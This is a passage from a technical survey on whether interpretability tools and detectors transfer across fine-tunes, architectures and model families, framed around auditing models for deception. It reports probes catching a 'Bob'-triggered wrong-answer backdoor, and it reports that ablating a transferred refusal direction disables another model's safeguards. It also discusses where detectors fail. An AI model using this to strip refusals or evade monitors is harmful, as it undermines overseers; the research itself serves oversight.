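The results are probably mixed partly because fine-tuning changes some models much more than others. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary comparison of fine-tuned models' activations with those of their base models. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction. After one kind of reinforcement learning, the similarity was at least 0.9998, so a dictionary that still works after such training has hardly been tested. For models trained to imitate a stronger model's output, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96.

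*SAEPO* (2026) kept an SAE fixed while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and code by reinforcement learning. Of the 1,000 features that were active most often before training, between 94.3% and 97.1% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This result is encouraging for common features, but it gives little evidence about rarely active ones, and an overseer looking for deception may care most about one of those.

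Compression is another common change. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested Google's original SAEs on Gemma models after removing some of the models' weights. For Gemma 3 1B, the SAE failed to reproduce 1.1% of the variation in the activations before pruning. This rose to 2.4% after half the weights were removed with Wanda, a method that takes activations into account, and to 7.7% when the smallest weights were simply removed. In the last case, the average number of active entries also fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Although the SAE still reproduced over 92% of the variation, many of its features had apparently stopped activating, so an alarm attached to one of them might no longer go off.

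An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its entries have become less useful for locating specific information. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows Pythia-160M, a small research model, through repeated training on model-generated text. Fine-tuning the SAE at each generation largely restored its reconstruction accuracy. But task-relevant information that a few entries had captured at first became harder to recover from so few entries, and fine-tuning didn't reverse this. An auditor who reuses an SAE should therefore measure its reconstruction error and also check that the labelled entries still respond to the same kinds of text.

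### How much does a common design save?

A simple model shows when sharing a design matters. Suppose that each design costs *F* once, for software and methods, and that each model costs *v*, for training dictionaries, labelling features and checking circuits. For *D* designs and *M* models:

total cost = *F* × *D* + *v* × *M*

Let *F* be 100 working days and consider ten models. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the balance changes:

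| Cost per model | One design | Five designs | Saved by sharing a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 300 days | 700 days | 400 days (57%) |
| 200 days | 2,100 days | 2,500 days | 400 days (16%) |

The saving is 400 days in both rows, but it makes little difference in the second, where almost all the work is on individual models. The logit lens belongs in the first row because it needs no training. SAEs and circuit tracing seem closer to the second because researchers had to do so much of the work described above separately for each model. By contrast, adding a model to nnterp can take as little as a short list of names.

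Shared weights could save more work than a shared design. Suppose the ten models consist of two base models and eight fine-tunes, and that adapting a dictionary to a fine-tune takes 40 days instead of 200. The total is then 100 + 2 × 200 + 8 × 40 = 820 days, 1,280 fewer than the 2,100 in the table. This saving depends on the dictionaries remaining usable after fine-tuning, and it does not apply to models that developers train from scratch.

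The formula probably overstates the burden of variety in one respect. It adds the full *F* for each new design, even if existing methods need only a small change to work on it.

### Do the tools have analogues in new designs?

Some researchers aren't very worried about new architectures because, they argue, many inspection methods are general and the others usually have close analogues. ROME, for example, is a technique for editing a fact stored in a transformer's feed-forward weights. In essence, it finds where changing the activations alters the answer, then makes a small, targeted change to the weights there. Neither step requires a transformer, and Jiang and Zhang (2026) note in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* that another group has already adapted ROME to Mamba.

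Mamba is a state-space model whose layers have a fixed-size memory, like DeltaNet's. Paulo and colleagues tested three inspection methods made for transformers on Mamba and on RWKV, a similar design. The models are old, but the results are still useful because both designs have a residual stream and lack attention.

The tuned lens worked much as it does on transformers, with predictions that improved steadily from layer to layer. Steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream to change behaviour, had a moderate effect. It shifted the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size, and barely affected sycophancy in either. For the third test, the researchers fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob". Probes trained only on easy questions that didn't mention Bob could still pick out the correct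 answers to hard questions that did, with an AUROC above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues also found that they could steer the models by altering the memory itself, an option that transformers lack.

Attention weights have an analogue as well. Take DeltaNet's table, with its forgetting factor α and writing strength β, and leave out the correction step for simplicity. If α and β are constant, the value of token *j* reaches the output at position *i* with this weight:

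weight = α^(*i* − *j*) × β × (key of *j* · query of *i*)

With α = 0.5, β = 1 and every dot product equal to 1, three successive tokens have the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1 at the third position. An inspector can read these roughly like attention weights. But they sum to 1.75 instead of 1, and weights of this kind can also be negative, so software written for attention may reject them or process them incorrectly. For instance, nnterp tests whether attention weights sum to 1. *TensorLens* (2026) cites work that derives broadly similar weights for Mamba, RWKV and Griffin.

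In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used such weights to look for parts of the activations that limit the model's performance. Mamba has no attention heads to inspect, so they derived an attention-style matrix for this search. Amplifying the parts they found improved results by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. However, the method was not very selective in locating a mechanism, as it picked out 668 of 768 candidates in the smallest Mamba model.

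Jiang and Zhang found a more serious problem. In Mamba, a gate controls how strongly each token writes to the memory, and it opens unusually wide at boundaries such as the start of a text. Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, and the channels in each head share a gate. Jiang and Zhang used the gate's activity to find the heads that specialise in the start of a text, which made up about 5% of the heads in a model with 2.7 billion weights. When they switched these heads off, the model went from finding a hidden piece of information in all 30 test documents to finding it in none.

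A second set of 254 heads, only 13 of which were in the first, had at least as large an effect on predictions near the start of a text, so the first set can't be assumed to be the circuit. Changing the gate signal itself moved the model's loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas suppressing the output of the same heads moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. (A rise of 1.5 nats means that the model gives the actual next token about 4.5 times less probability on average.) In the older Mamba-1, by contrast, the units that the probe selected did carry the effect. A tool may thus run on a new design and find something important there, even though the usual conclusion from its result no longer holds. Inspectors therefore need to repeat the causal tests for each new design, which adds to *F* even when the software needs little work.

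### Experts, parallel streams and loops

In their survey's section on transfer beyond transformers, Barez and colleagues regard the aims of interpretability research as largely independent of architecture, but not its current methods. They consider it an open question how to trace causes through successive updates of a state-space model's memory. Diffusion models are difficult for a different reason: many experiments use the next token to measure what a model is doing, but a diffusion model produces tokens at several positions at once.

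Their example for mixtures of experts is activation patching, the circuit test in which an inspector copies an activation from one run into another. In a mixture of experts, the copied activation may also cause later routers to choose different experts. The change in the output then reflects both the copied information and the different weights that processed it. Holding the choice of experts fixed in a second run would help separate these effects, much as circuit tracing holds attention fixed. The software doesn't always support this. For example, nnterp can load several mixtures of experts, but Dumas lists access to the router's scores as future work.

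The number of possible paths is another obstacle. A router that selects 8 of 256 experts can make about 410 trillion different selections in a single layer. An inspector would not need to examine them all, but a circuit found with one selection may not be the one the model uses with another. SAEs on the residual stream avoid much of this problem because the experts' outputs are already combined there. The Qwen team trained such SAEs on two mixture-of-experts models, and added versions with four times as many entries to capture finer detail.

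The survey doesn't discuss hybrids, parallel residual streams or looped layers. An inspector can infer from these designs how the tools would have to change, though this is weaker evidence than a test on trained models. In a hybrid, residual-stream tools should work at every layer, but circuit tracing would need to hold fixed the gates, keys and queries in the layers without attention. Sparse attention raises the same difficulty as expert routing, since patching an activation can change which tokens the indexer selects.

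Even simple inspection tools are harder to use on a model with four parallel streams. To apply the logit lens, an inspector first has to combine the streams as the model does at its output, and the result may be misleading if earlier layers distribute information differently among the streams. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that covers all four streams has inputs four times as long as an SAE for one stream. If its dictionary grows in proportion, it has 16 times as many weights. Four separate SAEs would have only four times as many weights in total, but might miss features that are spread across streams.

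A looped model such as GLM-5.4 runs layer 40 twice for each token, producing two residual-stream activations, and software that stores one activation per layer may keep only one of them. A probe trained on the first pass may not work on the second. The usual tests of a circuit can also give different results, because removing a head's weights affects both passes while replacing its activation affects only one.

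## Do models of the same design learn the same mechanisms?

Inspectors could avoid repeating much of their work for each model if separately trained networks learned the same features and circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the hypothesis that they do, called universality, in 2020 research on image-recognition networks.

Olah and colleagues, quoted in Trott's (2025) *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, wrote that if the hypothesis is true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features that applies to every model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that developers stop changing them every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for an intermediate case, in which some lessons carry over and others have to be learned again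 for each model.

### What "the same mechanism" means

Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so Trott lists five other ways mechanisms in two models could correspond. The examples below concern heads that attend to the previous token.

| Correspondence | Example of a claim about several models |
|---|---|
| Functional | All of them have heads that attend to the preceding token |
| Positional | These heads are about halfway through the layers |
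| Developmental | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relational | A later head uses their output to continue repeated sequences |
| Configurational | Their weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The other kinds of correspondence are useful to an inspector. For example, positional correspondence narrows the search for a circuit in a new model, and developmental correspondence suggests when in training to look for it.

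### One design, different solutions

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues tested universality on single neurons by comparing five GPT-2 models with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance factors such as the starting weights. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons had counterparts in the other models that responded to the same text. This limits how often a neuron's label can be reused in another model, but the models may still share features spread over many neurons.

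Networks can also solve the same task with different algorithms. The best-known example is modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock face, where 10 + 11 = 9. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described two solutions in 2023, both of which place the numbers on a circle, so that each number *a* has an angle θₐ. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ · cos θ_b − sin θₐ · sin θ_b

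The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. The midpoint between 4 and 5 lies towards 4:30, and the midpoint between 10 and 11 lies towards 10:30, at the other end of the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 9 has its midpoint on this line, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 3 and 9, whose midpoint is the centre, so the network needs more than one circle.

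Small changes to the training settings or starting weights could lead a network to learn either the clock or the pizza algorithm, and some networks combined several algorithms. An inspector who knew only the clock algorithm would search a pizza network for a multiplication it doesn't perform. However, some of the settings changed how the network used attention, so the designs compared were not all identical. Modular addition is also much simpler than any task an overseer is likely to care about.

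Trott's own experiment holds the design fixed more strictly. It uses Pythia, a set of research models whose developers trained every size on the same data, and covers nine seeds for each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. For each head *h*, Trott measured how much attention it pays to the preceding token, averaged over a sentence of *n* tokens:

*R*_h = (1 / (*n* − 1)) × Σᵢ *a*ᵢ,ᵢ₋₁, for *i* = 2, …, *n*

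He repeated this at 16 points during training. In all four model sizes, heads with high scores appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads appeared slightly earlier and reached higher scores in larger models.

The location of these heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Their location also varied between model sizes, although there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers. An inspector would therefore have to search for the heads again in each model, even if the design and data were the same. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the prediction, so they may still differ in function.

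### Different designs, similar features

Models with different designs can be surprisingly similar. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer Pythia-160M with the state-space model Mamba-130M. Both learned from the same text dataset and use the same tokens.

The researchers trained SAEs on every layer of both models and recorded how strongly each feature responded to a million tokens of text. For every Pythia feature *i*, they then looked for the most similar Mamba feature *j* in any layer:

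score of *i* = maxⱼ correlation(activations of *i*, activations of *j*)

A score of 1 means that the two features rise and fall together exactly. Lower scores are harder to interpret, because two SAEs trained on the same model also learn somewhat different features. Wang and colleagues therefore measured this difference, and the difference between two Pythia models, to have something to compare the result with. They later repeated the experiment on larger models:

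| Comparison | Small models | Models with 2.8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| Two Pythia models | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

For the small models, the average score falls by 0.081 from one Pythia model to another, and by only another 0.044 when the architecture changes too. More than 60% of the features matched about as well in Mamba as in the second Pythia model, with scores less than 0.05 apart. Single neurons matched much worse than the features, averaging 0.291. Random features would almost never average above 0.196.

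In the larger models, the change of architecture accounts for more of the difference. Using a second Pythia model lowers the score by 0.031, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.055. Results also depend on which designs one compares. Pythia features had an average score of 0.61 in RWKV, and RWKV features scored 0.49 in Pythia.

The best matches were mostly very simple features, such as ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Features with a more abstract theme had lower scores, partly because two of them can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. Wang and colleagues therefore could not identify any feature that existed in only one architecture. This is a problem for an overseer because a feature related to deception would probably be abstract and might be rare enough for the SAEs to miss.

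The researchers also compared the circuits that Transformers and Mamba use to repeat earlier text. When a text contains "Ms Okafor" and later "Ms", a language model tends to predict "Okafor" again. Transformers do this with an induction circuit, in which one attention head copies information about the preceding token and a later head uses it to find what followed "Ms" last time. Mamba has no attention heads, so the researchers replaced parts of its computation with values from altered texts and measured how much the correct token's score fell. Altering the memory in layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, far more than altering any other layer.

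Mamba follows the same general procedure, but it combines "Ms" and "Okafor" and stores the result one position later, at the token after "Okafor". An inspector who expected to find this at "Okafor" itself would see little effect from altering that position and might wrongly conclude that the circuit was missing.

If data and task produce most of the similarity between models, a standard architecture adds less to it. *Towards Universality* supports this only in part, because its experiment changed the architecture and kept the data fixed, so it can't show how much the models would have differed with other data. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, cite work by Li and colleagues which found that overlap in datasets and tasks causes models to represent inputs more similarly. These results suggest that two companies using the same design but different data might build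 models less alike than a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same data, though nobody in these studies made that comparison directly.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim than universality. They argue that as networks become larger and learn from more varied data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different designs and learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here, images and text are the shadows, and the models supposedly come to represent the world that produced them.

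Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for every task. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to include the best representation and therefore to converge on it. Finally, networks tend to find simple solutions, and the researchers expect this tendency to grow with size, which would narrow the range of solutions that large networks find.

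Huh and colleagues compared models by their mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, they listed the *k* inputs that one model represents most similarly to it, did the same for a second model, and calculated the share of inputs that the two lists have in common. If "cat" has the neighbours "dog", "kitten" and "wolf" in one model and "dog", "kitten" and "sofa" in the other, the overlap is two thirds.

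Among 78 vision models with various architectures and training methods, those that performed well on many tasks were more like one another than the poor performers were. In a second test, vision models were given images from Wikipedia and language models were given the captions. Better language models more closely matched the vision models in which items they treated as similar.

If the hypothesis is right, a standard design matters less as models improve, because capable models would converge anyway. A shared design might still make the weights of different models correspond. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained networks with the same architecture often end up in the same region of weight space once their units are reordered. Researchers have merged such networks into one, which requires corresponding weights. Networks with different designs may lack this correspondence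 even if they represent the world similarly.

Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the paper's four authors, told Quanta Magazine (*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026) that he thinks they are wrong. He points out that the Wikipedia images and captions were designed to contain very similar information, whereas much of what people see is hard to put into words. Phillip Isola, the senior author, replies that cases of agreement explain more than cases of disagreement.

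Philosophers have objected to the idea of a shared model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations align, but argues that they can't be converging on events in the world, because events aren't representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations alone can't settle what a representation is about. Overseers can largely set these objections aside, because a label could transfer between two models whether or not their common structure matches reality. However, they do need to consider that the measured similarity may be partly an artefact.

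### How CKA compares two models

Much of this evidence uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far two models agree about which inputs are similar. It works even if the models' units don't match, and has three steps:

1. Give both models the same inputs, record the activations, and subtract each unit's average.
2. For each model, make a table with the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs.
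3. Treat the two tables as long lists of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity between them.

With *K* and *L* for the two tables:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

Suppose that three models represent each animal by a single number, with the averages already subtracted:

| | Cat | Dog | Jellyfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Model B | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Model C | −2 | 1 | 1 |

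Models A and B have opposite activations but the same dot products, so their CKA is 1. For example, the dot product for cat and dog is 1 × 1 = 1 in A and (−1) × (−1) = 1 in B. Model C groups the dog with the jellyfish instead of the cat, and its CKA with A is 9 / √(36 × 36) = 0.25. In larger models, rotations also leave CKA unchanged, which makes it suitable for comparing residual streams.

The example's three inputs are far too few. With so few, two unrelated models with random activations would have an average CKA of 0.5, twice the CKA of A and C.

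### How much of the similarity is chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large models have a similar problem even with many more inputs. The chance level of CKA rises with the number of activations *d* and falls with the number of inputs *n*. A rough calculation for two models with independent random activations gives an expected CKA of about *d* / (*n* + *d*). For 1,000 inputs, that is 0.51 if *d* is 1,024 and 0.80 if *d* is 4,096. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so the effect should be smaller, but wider models can still look more alike by chance.

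Depth can have the same effect. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 64-layer models give 4,096.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that "cat" in the first might be paired with "jellyfish" in the second. They repeat this many times to find a threshold that scores rarely exceed by chance. They then set scores below the threshold to 0 and rescale the rest so that a perfect match remains 1. With a threshold of 0.80, for example, a score of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25. If a study reports the highest score over all layers, they also take the highest score over all layers for each shuffle.

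After this correction, the apparent convergence in CKA and similar global measures largely disappeared. The nearest neighbours in vision and language models still overlapped significantly, but the distances to those neighbours did not agree. Chance has much less influence on neighbour overlap. With 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs, random models of any width would share about 1% of their neighbours (10 / 999) on average.

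Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, not on a common global geometry. This helps an inspector less than universality would, because two models may both represent two sentences as similar without computing that similarity in the same way or using it for the same purpose.

### Similar inputs, different processing

Usama and Chang tested whether models with similar representations also reason similarly. They used 16 instruction-tuned transformers from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and did most of the analysis on the 14 smaller ones. The models answered 800 questions, 200 from each of four benchmarks covering school mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

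The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each question and trained a probe on each model to predict whether its answer would be correct. They called the layers before the first one where the probe did better than chance "pre-decision" and the rest "post-decision". Average CKA was 0.875 in pre-decision layers and 0.274 in post-decision layers, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. They infer that findings about how models process input should carry over between models, while findings about reasoning circuits in later layers probably won't.

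Chance could have inflated the 0.875, because 800 questions are few compared with the thousands of activations in many of these models. That makes the figure hard to interpret. Chance is less likely to explain the drop to 0.274, since both figures come from the same questions and models. But the layers near the output prepare tokens from different vocabularies, so they could differ even if the models reasoned alike. The researchers also report an average of 0.917 for deep layers without explaining how this fits with 0.274, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

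In one of their control experiments, the models had an average CKA of 0.864 before any training and 0.612 afterwards. Nearest-neighbour overlap, which is less prone to inflation, also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435. The common design evidently makes models look alike before they have learned anything, and training then makes them less alike. An auditor therefore can't take similar activations in two transformers as evidence that they learned the same mechanisms.

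The models' activations were more similar on questions that most models got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics showed the reverse, with 0.76 for hard questions and 0.89 for easy ones, perhaps because there are fewer ways to do arithmetic correctly. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more widely on questions they can't answer, which makes their activations less distinctive, but their evidence is only a correlation.

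They also tested whether shared information affects what models do. A probe for correct answers trained on one model was right 66% of the time on another, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common result. Removing the corresponding information from the activations changed 1.5% of answers. Only five questions were answered correctly by all 14 models, so the researchers repeated the test on the 224 that at least ten models got right, and the share of changed answers rose to 5.5%.

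This illustrates why an inspector should test whether a feature is causal before relying on it in another model. It doesn't show that shared features are generally inactive. A model can compute an answer without using an estimate of whether that answer is right, so one might not expect removing the estimate to change much.

In their last experiment, Usama and Chang switched off individual attention heads to find the one that changed the most answers. In four models that they classed as using ordinary multi-head attention, switching off that head changed between 43% and 63% of answers. In two models with grouped-query attention, it changed 20%. They warn that findings from older models with multi-head attention may not carry over to newer ones.

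This comparison appears to misclassify two of its four "multi-head" models. They belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which uses grouped-query attention according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026). Once they are moved, the grouped-query models range from 20% to 63%, and the figures for both remaining multi-head models fall within that range. The type of attention may well affect how models divide work among heads, but testing six models on 30 questions each doesn't establish that it does.

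### Shared geometry in 23 models

Hu and colleagues found more agreement in later layers. They compared 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using a version of CKA that corrects for small samples, and checked the results against shuffled data. At matching depths, most pairs had a CKA above 0.7 throughout the network, with a modest drop near the end.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the contrast. Hu and colleagues looked at how models represent words in sentences and short prompts, whereas Usama and Chang looked at the moment just before a model answers. Models could share a representation of "dog" in a late layer and still differ in how they answer a question about dogs.

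Hu and colleagues also studied how context changes a representation. They recorded a word's activations in a neutral prompt, then in prompts about, for instance, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes, and calculated the shift between them. To see whether models share these shifts, they used Qwen2.5-7B to predict the shifts in three other models:

predicted shift of a word = Σⱼ *s*ⱼ · (shift of word *j* in the target model) / Σⱼ |*s*ⱼ|

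Here *s*ⱼ measures how similar the two words' shifts are in Qwen. If "violin" and "cello" shift alike in Qwen, the target model's shift for "cello" gets a large weight in the prediction for "violin". The predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled similarities. The relation between words carried over, rather than a direction that an inspector could copy from one model to the other.

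Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had shifts more similar to those of Qwen2.5-32B. The correlation was 0.779, while the correlation for model size was 0.314 and not statistically significant. Capability may matter more than size, as the Platonic hypothesis would predict. But more capable models may also have better training data, and five of the models compared were smaller members of Qwen2.5-32B's family.

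Not all 23 models are independent, either. Mistral made its three Ministral 3 models by shrinking Mistral Small 3.1 and training the results to imitate it, so some of the similarity could come from their shared origin. All 23 are also transformers that predict the next token. The study is good evidence that similar designs from different developers can produce similar relations between concepts, but it can't show how much of this is due to the design.

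### When a finding can be generalised

Trott describes a trained model by its architecture, initial weights and training data. An inspector who finds a mechanism in one model has to say which of these can change without making the finding unreliable. The easiest first step is to compare versions of the same model trained from different random seeds, because a mechanism that doesn't recur across them is unlikely to recur across different companies' models. Few developers release several such versions. Pythia is useful because it includes them, although its models are small and old.

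Finding the same mechanism in models trained from several seeds still leaves considerable doubt about whether other runs would learn it. Suppose 28% of all training runs produced a model without the mechanism. The chance that nine randomly chosen runs would all have it is 0.72⁹, or about 5%. Finding it in nine out of nine runs therefore doesn't rule out that more than a quarter of all runs lack it. The calculation also assumes a random sample, but companies don't choose which models to release at random.

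Knowing why a mechanism is useful can partly offset this uncertainty. Trott considers induction heads good candidates for generalisation because they work on tokens, which every language model processes, and because copying repeated sequences helps predict text. Researchers have found them in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and at similar stages of training. Mamba's version suggests that training to predict text can produce the same function without attention heads.

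Deception is a much weaker candidate by these criteria. People define it by intentions and effects, not by patterns of tokens, and a model could deceive in many ways. Models may still share a representation of some of the information involved, and researchers have transferred directions for refusal and truthfulness from one model to another. But an overseer has no comparable reason to expect every model that deceives to use the same circuit, even if they share an architecture.

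## Can a detector built in one model be used in another?

Two models may represent a concept similarly but along different directions in their residual streams. An inspector who has found a direction for refusal in one model therefore needs to translate it before using it in another. Researchers have tried to learn this translation by giving both models the same inputs and comparing their internal activations.

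### Carrying a direction through a linear map

The largest test so far is by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They call the model with the known direction the source and the other model the target. For refusal, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run both models on the same prompts and record the residual stream at each prompt's last token, at the same relative depth, usually halfway through the layers. The prompts need no labels.
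2. Fit a linear map that predicts the target's activations from the source's.
3. Find the refusal direction in the source by subtracting its average activations on 128 harmless instructions from those on 128 harmful ones.
4. Send this direction through the map to get a direction in the target.
5. Add the result to the target's residual stream while it writes, and compare the effect with that of the target's own refusal direction and of random directions of equal size.

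The map is a matrix *W* with a row for every number in the source's stream and a column for every number in the target's, so the two models can have different dimensions. Let *X* and *Y* be the activations of the source and the target, with one row per prompt and the averages subtracted. Ridge regression, the fitting method used here, gives

*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*

and the carried direction is δ*W*, where δ is the source's direction. The number λ is a penalty on large entries in *W*. If the activations never vary in some direction, the data contain no information about how to translate it, and the penalty makes the map send it to zero.

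In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fit a second map from the target model back to the source, so that the source's probe can score the target's activations. They do this because a probe is a rule for scoring activations, whereas a steering direction is a displacement, which the forward map can convert in the same way as activations. Armstrong and colleagues use the forward map for both probes and steering directions.

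### Results for 110 pairs of models

Armstrong and colleagues used 11 chat models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral), with 1 to 72 billion weights. Each model can be the source for each of the other 10, which makes 110 ordered pairs. For refusal, they used Mistral-7B as a source but not as a target, because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with. That left 100 pairs.

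Besides the refusal direction, they carried a correctness direction, which scores candidate answers to a question, and a probe that separates positive from negative film reviews. They measured success by recovery:

recovery = (*E*_carried − *E*₀) / (*E*_native − *E*₀)

Here *E* is the share of harmless prompts that the target refuses, or its accuracy in choosing answers, and *E*₀ is the value without any tool. Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts normally, 82% with its own refusal direction, and 42% with one carried over from another model. The recovery is then (42 − 2) / (82 − 2) = 50%.

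The result depended mainly on the prompts used to fit the map:

| Map fitted on | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts like those the tool is for | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
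| 600 mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map (random direction) | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |
| No map (target's own tool) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |

ARC contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. A negative recovery means the tool picked answers less accurately than the model did using its own probabilities. Values slightly above 100% arise because the researchers computed the carried and native refusal directions from differently scaled activations.

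In the second row, the extra prompts for refusal were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, but 16 of each were usually enough. With 16 of each, recovery averaged 102%, and 97% of 500 runs recovered at least 80%. The weakest run recovered 44%.

The researchers also removed the transferred direction from the target model to see whether it would start complying with harmful requests. Removing a single transferred direction produced 82% of the effect of removing the target's own direction, and transferring a separate direction for each layer raised this to 101%. A method for disabling one model's safeguards can therefore work on another, although anyone with the access needed to do this could also find the direction in the target itself.

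The method saves little work for refusal, because an inspector can build the target's own direction from the same 16 prompts of each kind, and that direction recovers 97%. The carried tools were more useful when the concept couldn't be identified from the target's unlabelled activations. The ARC direction worked as well as one built from about 25 labelled questions, and a sentiment probe carried with ten unlabelled reviews was nine percentage points more accurate than one built from ten labelled reviews. This saves some labelling, but labelling 25 science questions is a small part of an audit. The method would be more useful for a concept with very few labelled examples.

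### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain the differences between maps by coverage, meaning how much the training data vary along the direction that the map has to carry. To calculate it, choose axes along which the source's training activations vary independently of one another. Let *a*ᵢ be the tool's component along axis *i*, and *s*ᵢ the sum of the squared activations along it, after subtracting the average. The map preserves the fraction *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + λ) of each component, and the coverage score is the length of what it preserves divided by the original length:

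*c* = √(Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ · *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + λ))²) / √(Σᵢ *a*ᵢ²)

Suppose the source model has only two activations per token and its refusal direction is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the training data vary only along the first axis, and λ is very small compared with that variation, the map keeps the 3 and loses the 4. The score is 3/5 = 0.6. If the target model represents everything exactly as the source does, its own refusal direction is also (3, 4), and the carried direction (3, 0) is 53° away from it.

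If we add some prompts that vary along the second axis, so that *s*₂ is nine times λ, the map preserves nine tenths of the 4, or 3.6. The score rises to √(3² + 3.6²) / 5 ≈ 0.94, and the carried direction is only about 3° off.

The researchers also proved a limit on the angle θ between the carried and native directions. It holds on average over random noise, provided that the two models' activations are linearly related on the prompts concerned:

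sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − *c*²)

The factor κ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. In the example it is 1, so the limit for a score of 0.6 is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, the sine of 53°. Assuming a linear relation seems reasonable for these models, since allowing the map to curve improved its predictions only slightly.

Training data that matches a tool's topic may still not cover the activations the tool works on. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the map fitted on them recovered only 16% of the ARC gain. The correctness direction scores a question followed by a candidate answer, and the training data contained only questions.

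In the experiments, refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But these thresholds don't apply to other tools. The map fitted on ordinary questions scored 0.64 for TruthfulQA and recovered 77%, but scored 0.88 for refusal and recovered only 54%. With the map's training data held fixed, the score also did not predict which pairs of models would transfer refusal well. A low score is therefore a reason not to trust a transferred detector, and although a high score is encouraging, an inspector would still have to test the detector in the target model.

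### How far coverage explains earlier results

Earlier studies disagreed about whether tools can move between models. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* reported that simple linear transformations were enough to steer one model with directions from another. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its map between models without prompts, using the vectors that models use to score output tokens, and could steer Llama 3 8B with directions from the 1B and 3B versions.

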